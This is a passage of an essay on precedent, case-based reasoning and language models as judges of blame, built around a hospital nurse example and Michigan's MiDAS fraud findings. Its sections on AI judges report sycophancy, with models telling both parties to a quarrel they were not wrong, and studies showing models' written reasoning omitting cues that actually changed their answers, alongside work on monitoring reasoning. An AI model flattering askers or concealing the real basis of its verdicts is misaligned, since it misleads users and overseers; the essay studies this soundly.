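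These programs need reliable descriptions of the facts. Mullins notes the difficulty of deciding whether a court with no evidence that an animal was on a lead should conclude that it wasn't. Similarly, the hospital's rota may not show that a nurse had just worked a night shift elsewhere. A program that treats unrecorded exhaustion as absent will blame her, even though she would have offered it as an excuse if asked. Someone must also decide whether seven hours on duty counts as exhaustion or only fourteen does, and simple factors hide that decision.

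More recent work uses precedent to examine systems that learn from data. It treats a system's training examples as legal cases, then uses the theory of precedent to analyse how the system draws on them, or how it should. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi, Prakken and Verheij, 2024) explains this approach and advances the theory behind it. The result model suits the approach because training data usually contain facts and outcomes but no reasons.

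A benefit agency could use the method on a program that looks for fraud. Suppose the agency once cleared a claimant who had failed to declare a part-time job but had mentioned it to an official by phone. The program now flags a claimant who did the same and also sent a letter about the job. If the letter counts in her favour, her case is at least as strong as the earlier one, and she can ask why the program treats her worse. If the program had cleared her, the agency could have cited the earlier case to justify the result.

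Van Woerkom and colleagues wrote software that computes with the theory and tested the model on a series of datasets. They report that the theory suits some types of dataset better than others, probably because applying it requires knowing which outcome each factor favors, and because it is of little use when similar cases often ended differently for no recorded reason. *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data* (2024), van Woerkom's extended abstract of the work, argues for explaining a system's decisions by examples. People are used to reasoning by analogy, it argues, and the training examples are real evidence because they typically serve as the standard that the system should meet. For findings of fraud, however, that standard is only what earlier officials decided, so a system can meet it perfectly while repeating their mistakes.

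*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), a doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, applies the theory to COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and concludes that the theory can contribute to transparency. An audit based on the theory might find a defendant who scored higher than someone whose record was worse in every respect. That would be a good reason to distrust the score, but passing the audit wouldn't make the score a measure of blame.

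A precedent can also justify an output it did not help produce, for instance if the agency's program cleared a claimant because of her postcode when a precedent happened to support clearing her.

### Predicting what earlier panels would have done

A statistical predictor uses past cases as evidence of what usually happens. A hospital group might train one on 1,000 disciplinary decisions, 900 of which blamed a nurse for skipping a check. Its appeal panel might then rule for the first time that a misleading label excuses this. For the lower panels, that one ruling would outweigh the 900. But retraining the predictor on all 1,001 outcomes would barely change it unless its developers gave the new case special weight. The same problem arises when an overruled case stays in the training data.

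The predictor's answers are also probabilities. It might give our nurse a 90 per cent chance of blame, but the panel still wouldn't know whether the precedents require blame or only permit it. Panels may have blamed most nurses in her position while remaining free to excuse any of them. If she asks for the leniency that the precedents allow, the fact that panels seldom grant it doesn't justify refusing her.

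The difference is even greater when earlier decisions conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example about trade secrets. The plaintiff wins one case. The defendant wins a second, even though the plaintiff's position is stronger and the defendant's weaker than in the first. Under the result model, a third case can then fall under both precedents, so the court would have to decide it for both sides. A predictor would still produce a percentage, and its user might never learn of the conflict. A judge would want to know which court made each decision and whether the second court knew about the first case.

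A classifier, a program that sorts cases into outcomes, could still follow precedent. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents both of Horty's models as classifiers. But training a system to match past outcomes doesn't by itself ensure that it respects the ranking the cases establish. A programmer could add a check that rejects any verdict whose stated reason makes the precedents inconsistent. For the nurse's case, this check would take a few lines of code and be more dependable than a tired panel.

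Such a check works only if the system states a reason in terms of the recorded factors. Language models have made this easier, because they can read an old decision, identify its factors and compare them with a new case. But, like people, they can also describe the nurse's conduct in whichever way supports the verdict they are about to give. Experiments can test whether they apply the comparison reliably.

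### Whether morality has precedents

The hospital's rules may require the panel to follow the earlier decision, but the injured patient has no such rules to follow. If he blames the nurse for skipping the check, it would be odd to tell him he can't because a panel excused someone else two years ago.

Casuistry, a tradition of moral reasoning from cases, gives past judgements an important role. Casuists start from cases that seem clear and ask how far a new case resembles them. Most of us are more certain that a driver isn't to blame if his steering fails without warning than we are of any general theory of excuses. We can then ask if a nurse who trusted a misleading label is more like him or more like a driver who never had his car inspected. Casuistry got a bad name partly because Pascal mocked the casuists of his day for finding excuses for nearly everything. Past cases can't guide someone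 who always finds a difference that lets him set the awkward ones aside.

An argument from consistency also requires the patient to identify a relevant difference if he blames the nurse but excused her colleague for the same thing. If he can't find one, he could blame the colleague as well or forgive the nurse, and consistency alone doesn't determine which. But a court bound by precedent must follow the earlier judgement unless it can distinguish or overrule it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, individuals normally feel free to reconsider a past decision, while institutions often treat one as a constraint whether or not it was right.

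The objection to moral precedent is therefore that past moral errors aren't binding. If the panel was wrong to excuse the first nurse, excusing others for the same bad reason is wrong too. Nor does wrongly blaming one person justify blaming the next, which would only add a second injustice. According to the encyclopedia, consistency is a reason to follow earlier decisions, but it doesn't justify following wrong ones. That seems correct about blameworthiness, because whether a nurse deserves blame depends on what she did and why, not on an earlier panel's mistake about somebody else.

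The old decision could still change what the panel may fairly do to her. If the hospital had told its staff that a misleading label was an adequate excuse, she could complain that it was punishing her for something it had officially tolerated. She might even be less blameworthy if the decision had led her to believe that the second check was a formality. This argument protects people from unexpected harshness, so it gives the panel no reason to repeat a harsh mistake. A nurse whom the panel had wrongly blamed for the same thing could reasonably ask it to reopen her case, but she would gain nothing if it blamed somebody else.

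Precedent is more useful when neither verdict would be wrong, as may be the case when the reasons for blaming and excusing a nurse are evenly balanced. If one panel has already decided how much a dismissed alarm matters, following its decision keeps the next nurse's verdict from depending on who is on the panel that week. Similarly, a parent who didn't scold one child for forgetting a promise has some reason not to scold the other for the same thing, even if scolding both would also have been fair.

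A machine that learns morality only from decided cases has no obvious way to recognise that some of them were wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes an early neural network that Marcello Guarini (2006) trained on ethical dilemmas, with answers he treated as correct, so that it could judge new ones. The system had trouble reclassifying cases, and Guarini accepted that casuistry alone was not enough for machine ethics. The encyclopedia also criticises a later system whose designers counted a moral decision as correct only if it matched the majority view in psychological studies. Such a system can describe people's judgements, but if most people judge nurses too harshly, its judgements of nurses will also be too harsh.

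### Who may overrule when the decider is a machine

Suppose the hospital group lets a program decide routine cases and requires it to follow the panel's precedents. The program could apply the old case about the misleading label consistently, but if that case was wrongly decided, the program would repeat the error on every ward until someone stopped it. Human panels repeat errors too, but their members can criticize a precedent when they apply it and ask a higher panel to reconsider it.

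If the program may distinguish cases, as even the lowest courts may, each new distinction it draws adds to the ranking of reasons. A junior panel might add a few distinctions a year, but a program that decides thousands of cases could settle the weight of nearly every excuse before a senior panel had considered any of them. The group could avoid this by making the senior panel's decisions binding on the program without making the program's decisions binding on anyone. The drawback is that two nurses in the same position might receive different verdicts from the program, and neither could cite the other's case as a precedent.

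Simple versions of the reason model don't help to design such an arrangement, because they treat all precedents alike. Broughton's *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint* argues that a model of American law must distinguish a court's own past decisions from those of the courts above it. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) builds on this distinction. If a lower court ignores a binding decision from a higher one, lawyers call its decision *per incuriam* (made through lack of care), and on this model later courts can discard it. The hospital group could treat the program's mistakes the same way, so that one verdict that ignored the appeal panel wouldn't cast doubt on all the other precedents.

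The program shouldn't overrule the panel unless someone with authority over the panel has given it that power. In practice, its developers may overrule the panel without noticing. If they retrain the program and it begins blaming nurses who relied on misleading labels, it has stopped following the old precedent, although no panel has declared that precedent wrong. When a court overrules a case, lawyers can read the court's reasons and ask what should happen to people already judged under the old law. After a software update, the nurses may notice only that more of them are losing cases.

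The hospital group could guard against this by testing each new version of the program on the panel's precedents before using it. If the new version reached a different verdict in the case of the misleading label, the group would have to reject the update or ask the panel whether to overrule its earlier decision.

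## How do language models judge blame, and are the reasons they give the real ones?

The hospital group's test would show whether a program still reached the old verdicts, but not why it reached them. Suppose a language model reads the nurse's file, finds her at fault, and writes that a careful nurse would have done the second check. The nurse might ask whether it would have reached the same verdict about a more likeable nurse, and whether the missing check really led to the verdict. Researchers have investigated both questions by changing one detail of a case and seeing whether the verdict changes.

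### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known experiment of this kind was first run on human judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, using briefs the researchers had written. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which independently varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. The defendant's characteristics were legally irrelevant, and law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

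Contrary to what the professors expected, the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they affirmed the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's appeal to their sympathy.

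The experiment had only 31 judges, about eight for each version, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain, and a modest effect of precedent could easily have been missed. The precedent was also weak. But *Judges in the Lab*, an experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, could barely detect an effect of precedent either.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o. Its decisions, like the students', were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. Tech.co's *Study* reports that it followed the law in over 90 per cent of cases, against 85 per cent for the students. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist judge. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) illustrates the term with a statute that allows 15 days for an appeal and makes no exceptions. If a party files on day 16 because his lawyer was in hospital, a formalist judge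 dismisses the appeal, while another judge might accept it because the rule's purpose doesn't require such harshness.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o less formalist by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. Its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their work that the chatbot Claude drafted and they lightly edited, suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but the experiment shows only that one model resisted the prompts they tried.

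Whether the nurse should welcome a formalist judge depends on what "sympathy" includes. If it means that she is charming, or that she reminds the chairman of his daughter, she doesn't deserve it, and granting it would be unfair to her less charming colleagues. But people also sympathize with a nurse in the fourteenth hour of a shift, and a judge who dismisses everything outside the rule will ignore her exhaustion, even though it bears on how much she is to blame.

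In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to be just. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict judges' decisions, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

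This is a serious weakness in a judge of blame. Someone who asks whether the misleading label excuses the nurse wants to know how much the label should weigh against the skipped check, and they can't learn that from "the rule required a check" or "she meant well." The models' verdicts also varied much less than people's. That consistency is good if the verdicts are sound, but a model that misjudges how exhaustion affects blame will repeat the error for every exhausted nurse.

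### Whether models are always the stricter judges

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, repeats a different experiment. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in a car accident case. The researchers varied whether the case fell under Wyoming's rule, which selects the state where the accident happened, or South Dakota's looser standard, which selects the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The researchers took that to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

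GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study, also gives results for other models:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' 52 per cent is about what tossing a coin would achieve, but part of the gap may come from how the researchers defined a correct answer. A standard leaves judges some discretion, and *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, reports that the judges followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, although the difference was not statistically significant. A score of 50 per cent also need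 not mean guessing. If half the cases were in each state, a model that always chose the place of the accident would get the Wyoming cases right and the South Dakota cases wrong.

Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy influenced the judges in the experiment, which complicates the contrast between sympathetic judges and strict machines. Perhaps a driver in a dispute about state law arouses weaker feelings than a man accused of war crimes. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that, in a study of sexual assault cases, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for convicting, but showed the same psychological biases. A jury question about whom to believe leaves more room for prejudice than a legal brief, which calls for applying a rule.

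The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the same company but scored 50 points apart in the table, so there is little reason to assume that the successors of these models will behave the same way.

### Quarrels on the internet

Most people who ask a chatbot about blame want to know about a personal quarrel. Researchers can find many such quarrels on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict, perhaps over a wedding invitation or an unpaid loan. Other users say whether the writer, the other person, both or neither was in the wrong, and researchers can compare a model's answer with theirs.

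In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave more than 10,000 of these posts to seven models. Each model was fairly consistent when asked about the same post again, but the models often disagreed with one another and with the forum, so the answer a person gets depends on which company's chatbot she uses.

Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 answers from five leading models on whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and money can fully compensate the other party. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about whether this sort of breach is wrong. A business owner who consults one chatbot gets one side of that dispute and may not learn that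 there is another.

Models also tend to side with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, tested 11 models on the forum's posts, among other material. In one test, they gave models the same conflict from each side, with the person at fault asking in one conversation and the person wronged asking in the other. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both people they were not in the wrong.

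Something similar could happen at the hospital. The nurse asks a chatbot whether she was to blame, mentions the label and the long shift, and is told that anyone would have made the same mistake. The patient asks the same chatbot and is told that he has every right to be angry at her carelessness. Only the person asking has changed. Both answers might be defensible, since an understandable mistake can still be careless. But if the first denies that she was at fault and the second affirms it, at least one is wrong.

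This probably happens because developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people often like to hear that they were right. A friend has the same incentive to take your side, but you usually know this and discount what he says. A chatbot's answer, though, reads like the opinion of an impartial stranger.

### Why agreeing with most people doesn't make a verdict correct

A model that agreed with the forum on every post would still have only the writer's account to go on, and people who write about their own quarrels leave things out. The voters read the same accounts, so the model's perfect score would include every case in which a one-sided story had misled them.

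A majority can still be good evidence. If 11 people judge a case independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and larger groups do better. This result, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, requires people to judge independently and to be right more often than not. If each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, perhaps because they share a prejudice against agency nurses, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Forum users also read one another's comments before voting, so a thousand votes may represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgments.

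The same caution applies when several models agree. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acquitted a teenager of helping in a crime because the evidence showed little more than his presence. In the real case, a judge had quickly convicted him, and an appeal court had upheld the conviction. The models may have been right, and their argument about mere presence is respectable. But because they learned from much of the same text, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people with separate experiences.

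Sentencing research can easily treat agreement as accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average of the judges' sentences, while conceding that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the study suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately.

An example shows the weakness of this inference. Five judges sentence the same offender to two, three, four, five and six years. Their average sentence is four years, and they differ from it by 1.2 years on average. A model that always gives four years matches the average exactly. But if the right sentence is two years, the model is two years too harsh, and the most lenient judge, who was as far from the average as anyone, was right. Staying close to the average removes the variation between judges, which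 is useful, but keeps any error they share.

In some areas of law, the standard depends partly on what ordinary people think. A person is negligent if they failed to take reasonable care, and *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) examines whether models can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness. If the law required the panel to apply ordinary people's sense of what a careful nurse would do, a model that predicted it well would give the panel relevant evidence. That evidence wouldn't settle whether the nurse deserves blame, since ordinary people can be too harsh.

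### How to test a stated reason

A model may reach a correct verdict but give reasons that had nothing to do with it. Stated reasons are faithful to the degree that they are the ones that produced the verdict. Posner doubts that models' reasons are faithful. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said of their legal arguments that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

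Researchers can't simply ask the model, since its answer would be another statement in need of testing. They can instead change an input that should make no difference. The hospital might do this with the nurse's file as follows:

1. Give the model the file 100 times and count how often it blames her.
2. Change her nationality, leave everything else alone, and give it the file another 100 times.
3. Compare the two counts.
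4. If they differ, read the reasons and see whether any of them mention her nationality.

Suppose the model blames the nurse 40 times when she has one nationality and 70 times when she has the other, and every explanation discusses only the check, the label and the alarm. The change of nationality accounts for the extra 30 verdicts, but nobody could learn that from the explanations. It would also be impossible to tell which 30 of the 70 verdicts depended on her nationality, because each explanation reads like a reasonable account of why she was at fault.

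The explanations might still be partly faithful. Perhaps the model treated the nurse as less believable because of her nationality, and then blamed her because it rejected her statement that her colleague had claimed to have done the check. "Her account is not credible" would then be a real reason for the verdict, but it would leave out the prejudice behind that judgment, which is what she most needs to know.

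The format of a question, like nationality, is an irrelevant input that can change a model's answer. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested models on how ordinary speakers would understand legal texts, a question on which some American judges have consulted chatbots. It found that changing the question's format could produce very different conclusions. A model is unlikely to mention the format when it gives reasons for its interpretation, even if the format affected it.

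The test depends on choosing an input that is irrelevant. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) uses 500 criminal cases written by GPT-5.4 in an experiment on simulated jurors. Some defendants' backgrounds fit a stereotype likely to arouse sympathy, while others go against it, such as a rich and successful member of a minority group. The defendants also make statements that plead for sympathy, show remorse, justify what they did, or combine these. A verdict that changes with the defendant's wealth usually looks like bias. But a justification is supposed to affect the verdict, so a juror who is swayed by one may only be doing the job properly.

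### What the tests have found

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports an early test of whether the reasons models give are the real ones. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions, rearranged so that the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasoning that didn't mention the pattern. On questions about social stereotypes, they also defended stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

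Later models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and R1's about 39 per cent.

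These percentages come from quiz questions, so they can't be applied to findings of fault. A professor's opinion is some evidence about the answer to a quiz question, and it can be reasonable to be influenced by it. But it is troubling when a model's explanation leaves that influence out. A student who relied on the professor's opinion and then wrote a page of physics as though she had worked out the answer herself would be misleading her examiner, even if the answer was right.

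Other researchers think such results make written reasoning look less informative than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints too complicated for a model to use without working something out. The models nearly always showed this working in their written reasoning. Later that year, OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's reasoning was much better at detecting misbehaviour than monitoring only its actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor.

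The two sets of results are consistent, because a model has to write out only the steps it can't do otherwise, and it can use an easy cue without mentioning it. If an agency's model cheated a claimant through an elaborate calculation, its written reasoning would probably reveal it. A prejudice against an agency nurse needs no calculation, so when the model discusses two considerations at length, the prejudice can decide which one prevails without being mentioned, and these are the cases where the nurse would most like to see the real reason.

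Although Katz and Zamir did not design their experiments to test faithfulness, the results point the same way. Requiring people to give reasons affected their decisions, but requiring models to do so had little effect. Having to write a justification can make a person notice that they don't have one. If models reach the same verdicts whether or not they have to justify them, the justifications may have less influence on those verdicts.

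### Human judges rationalise too

Spamann and Klöhn's experiment also showed that the judges' written reasons were not faithful to the causes of their decisions. The decisions varied with the defendant, but the judges didn't mention his characteristics in their reasons. They discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on the outcome, along with other legal and policy considerations.

Some of those judges may have known what they were doing and left it out of their reasons because it was not a respectable ground. But people also give false reasons sincerely. In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. Shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, praised its quality, and denied that its position had influenced them. The models that kept choosing option A made much the same mistake.

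People can also be led to defend moral opinions they did not express. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked people to mark how far they agreed with moral statements, then used a trick page to reverse some of the statements without telling them. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and more than half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally marked. Those arguments would be hard to tell from sincere ones, and in a sense they were sincere.

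If the nurse objects that a machine's reasons may not be its real ones, the same objection applies to the panel. Posner thinks the models may have inherited the problem from judges, who publish legal reasons for decisions that partly have other causes. The models then learn from what judges publish. He calls the gap between how judges justify decisions and how they make them the "paradox of the official story".

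Posner and Saran treat judges' departures from the rules as a possible strength, because departing from the rules lets judges avoid unjust results. That would explain why experienced judges differ from students. But if the sympathetic defendant deserved more lenient treatment, the judges could have said so and let others criticise that view. Acting on a consideration while leaving it out of the opinion is hard to defend as wisdom, and it gives the unsympathetic defendant good reason to be suspicious.

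### Should machines face a stricter standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. When a judge explains a decision, we accept an account of what she was trying to achieve and what she took to be the facts, without asking for a scan of her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think a machine's decision should need the same kind of explanation, and that demanding to see a system's inner workings could set a higher standard than is necessary or even helpful.

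Their argument has more force now than when they wrote it, because language models now give reasons for their verdicts. It also matters in practice. Suppose a hospital rejects a model because 30 in 100 of its verdicts depend on nationality, and goes back to a panel whose verdicts depend on nationality just as often. The hospital has avoided a model that gives unfaithful reasons, but the nurses are no better off, and nobody will measure how often nationality affects the panel's verdicts.

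Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency*, reply that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations, and apply their arguments to automated transport decisions. Several differences between models and panels support a double standard in judging blame as well.

People know a good deal about how other people rationalise. The nurse can guess that a tired chairman wants to go home, or that a manager who bought the vials would rather blame somebody else, and she can ask for another chairman. She has no such familiarity with a model whose verdict changes with the format of a question. Explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and aims works well because people mostly behave as those explanations lead us to expect. A model's fluent sentences don't show that such explanations work for it too, so that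 has to be tested.

Another difference, which also came up with juries, is that one model can repeat the same bias in hundreds of hospitals.

The most important difference is that a model can be tested. The hospital can give it the nurse's file two hundred times with a single detail changed, without earlier attempts affecting later ones. It can't do that with the chairman. Even Spamann and Klöhn, who studied real judges in a laboratory, could show only that the defendant's characteristics affected the judges as a group, not which judges would have decided otherwise. It seems reasonable to expect more evidence from whoever can produce it easily, much as we expect clinical trials from a pharmaceutical company but not from someone who makes a cough remedy at home.

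This defends a stricter standard of testing, but Zerilli and colleagues are right that unfaithful reasons shouldn't bar machines from judging if they don't bar people. If tests showed that irrelevant details affected a model's verdicts less often than the panel's, the model's imperfect explanations would be a poor reason to prefer the panel. There may be other reasons to prefer people, even if the reasons they give are no truer. Posner said of evenly balanced cases, "I want a human to flip the coin", because people could then argue about the result.

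### Attacking a reason that was not the real one

A reason that did not produce a model's verdict can still be a good reason for it. If a model's output blames a nurse for skipping a check on the grounds that she had time to do it and no emergency prevented her, whether those claims are true doesn't depend on what produced the verdict. The nurse can rebut them if she has a record showing that a patient across the corridor had stopped breathing.

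If the stated reason produced the verdict, correcting the mistake in it should at least sometimes change the verdict. The hospital can check this by giving the model the corrected file. If the reason didn't produce the verdict, the model may return the same verdict with a new justification, perhaps that she should have called for help. If she refutes that too, the model may give a third. Human panels also do this, but repeatedly changing their justification takes some effort and causes them some embarrassment, while a model can write a new one in seconds.

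The hospital could tie a finding of fault to the reasons given for it by deciding that the finding is valid only if those reasons hold up. If the person blamed refutes them, the finding lapses, and anyone who still wants to blame her has to bring a new charge. The reasons would then matter even if they had played no part in producing the verdict. In roughly the same way, a chairman can be bound by a sound but insincere justification once he has signed it.

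Such a rule protects her against bad reasons, but a model could still apply good reasons selectively. It might find a sound criticism of every agency nurse and a sound excuse for every permanent one. When the considerations are evenly balanced, each verdict could survive scrutiny on its own, and only someone who compared many files or ran the test with the nurse's employer changed would see the unfairness.

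Explanations can also do harm. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) worry about explanations that a system produces after its decision, because designers control what these contain and can use them to give people a false sense of understanding and control. Such an explanation typically describes a change that would have led to a different result. If a program tells the nurse that it would have cleared her had she recorded her overtime, she alone may seem to blame for the finding. But she could not have known that the program would rely on that record, and the explanation leaves out the hospital, which chose the program.

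An explanation of that kind may be faithful, in that an entry for overtime would have changed the output. But it doesn't justify blaming her, because she was exhausted whether or not anyone recorded it. She has a better basis for an objection if the program gives a reason that is supposed to show she was at fault, even if that reason played no part in the verdict, because she can dispute it and require somebody to decide whether she is right.

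## Why is a decision without reasons hard to contest?

The nurse can dispute a doubtful reason, but some decision-makers give no reasons. Suppose the hospital writes to her: "The panel has found you at fault for the injection. You may appeal within 30 days." She knows better than the panel what she did that night, but she doesn't know which part of it the panel blames her for.

### What an appeal can attack

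The nurse could dispute a finding of fact, the norm that the panel applied, the way it applied that norm to her, or its authority to decide. Here is an example of each:

| Target | What the panel may have thought | What she could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | She had time for the second check | The ward log shows that a patient across the corridor had stopped breathing |
| Norm | Nurses must do the check even in an emergency | The hospital's rules make an exception for emergencies |
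| Application | The misleading label did not excuse her | The same panel excused another nurse because of such a label |
| Authority | The manager who bought the vials could sit on the panel | The rules exclude anyone with a stake in the outcome |

If the panel had written that it blamed her because she had time for the check, she could look for the log and ignore the other possible reasons. With only a verdict, she has to prepare for every reason the panel might have had, including blaming her for the alarm or for misreading the vial.

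Suppose there are ten possible grounds, and she has a 90 per cent chance of refuting any one of them. If the panel names its ground, she has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If it names none, and the appeal body upholds the verdict unless she refutes every ground, her chance falls to about 35 per cent, assuming that success on one ground doesn't affect the others. Her real chance would be lower, because she has the same 30 days to prepare ten replies as she would have had for one.

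Her replies can also undermine one another. She might say that a colleague told her he had done the check, and also that an emergency left her no time for it. Both could be true, but if she offers every available excuse, she begins to sound as if she has no good one. She may even give the panel new reasons to blame her. If the panel had never noticed the alarm, her explanation of why she dismissed it will draw their attention to it.

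She can't properly accept the verdict either. An apology for skipping the check would be beside the point if the panel blamed her for something else, and she wouldn't know what to do differently on her next shift.

A decision without reasons does less harm when there is only one possible reason for it. A driver who gets a ticket for parking in front of a fire station can guess why, but findings of fault rarely have just one possible explanation.

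### Burdens, deadlines and reviewers

At the original hearing, the hospital should have to prove that the nurse was at fault. A verdict without reasons tends to reverse this burden, because the hospital can point to the verdict while she has to prove her innocence of an unspecified charge. People rarely keep evidence for that purpose. The ward log may record an emergency, but probably nobody wrote down what her colleague told her about the check.

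She may also miss the deadline to appeal. She may spend three of her four weeks asking the hospital what it thinks she did, or wait for someone to correct what looks like a clerical error. After the deadline, the appeal body may consider only whether she had a good excuse for being late, not whether the verdict was right.

If she does appeal in time, the reviewer has the verdict and the file but no reasoning to examine. He could look for any reason that would support the verdict, and a file about a night when a patient came to harm will usually contain one, but the panel may not have relied on it. If he instead sends the case back for reasons, she has to wait longer, and the panel can write them with the appeal in mind.

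Or he could hear the whole case again and require the hospital to prove its case. This protects her well and is the best argument against worrying too much about reasons at the first stage. If a full rehearing is easy to get, a verdict without reasons is little more than an accusation. But she has to ask for it, and people who can't tell what they have done wrong may see little point in asking. Fuller held that a hearing has a point only if the parties' arguments can affect the result, and she can't count on that if she has to guess what to argue about.

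### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for fraud in benefit claims. When the program flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. In its March 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted a typical opening: "A question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim." The form listed the penalties for fraud but contained nothing about what the agency suspected.

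Claimants had ten days to reply to a multiple-choice questionnaire. If they missed the deadline or chose certain answers, MiDAS determined that they had committed fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan also recounts that the program reviewed six years of past claims and sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using. Claimants found to have committed fraud received a notice that began, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", but didn't identify the actions or the information. For some kinds of fraud, the penalty could be four times the overpayment.

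The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023) describes how such a notice affected Lillian Scott. On 9 May 2014, the agency issued her six documents under four case numbers. In one, it stated that she had left her job for personal reasons and so had no right to benefits. In another, it accused her of fraud in the standard wording. She missed the deadline for an appeal, and the agency took money from her tax refunds and wages. When she protested in 2018, it replied that she was too late.

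The agency argued that she could have worked out why it had found fraud by reading all the documents together. The court disagreed, because the notice about her job didn't allege that she had lied about why she left. The agency had told her why it thought she had been overpaid, but not why it thought she was to blame. The court gave her 30 days to challenge the fraud finding, nine years after the agency made it. One Michigan Court of Appeals judge dissented and would have upheld the rulings against her.

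Scott said she never received the notices, but the judge who first heard her case didn't believe her, and the state's highest court let that finding stand. Her case was therefore about what the notices contained, not whether they arrived. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two other claimants with different problems. Teddy Broe said he missed his notices because the agency sent them to an online account he no longer used, so better reasons in them would not have helped him. Grant Bauserman learned that he owed $19,910 and protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund while his protest was pending. The agency later declared its findings against both men wrong and returned the money. The court allowed them to sue for damages.

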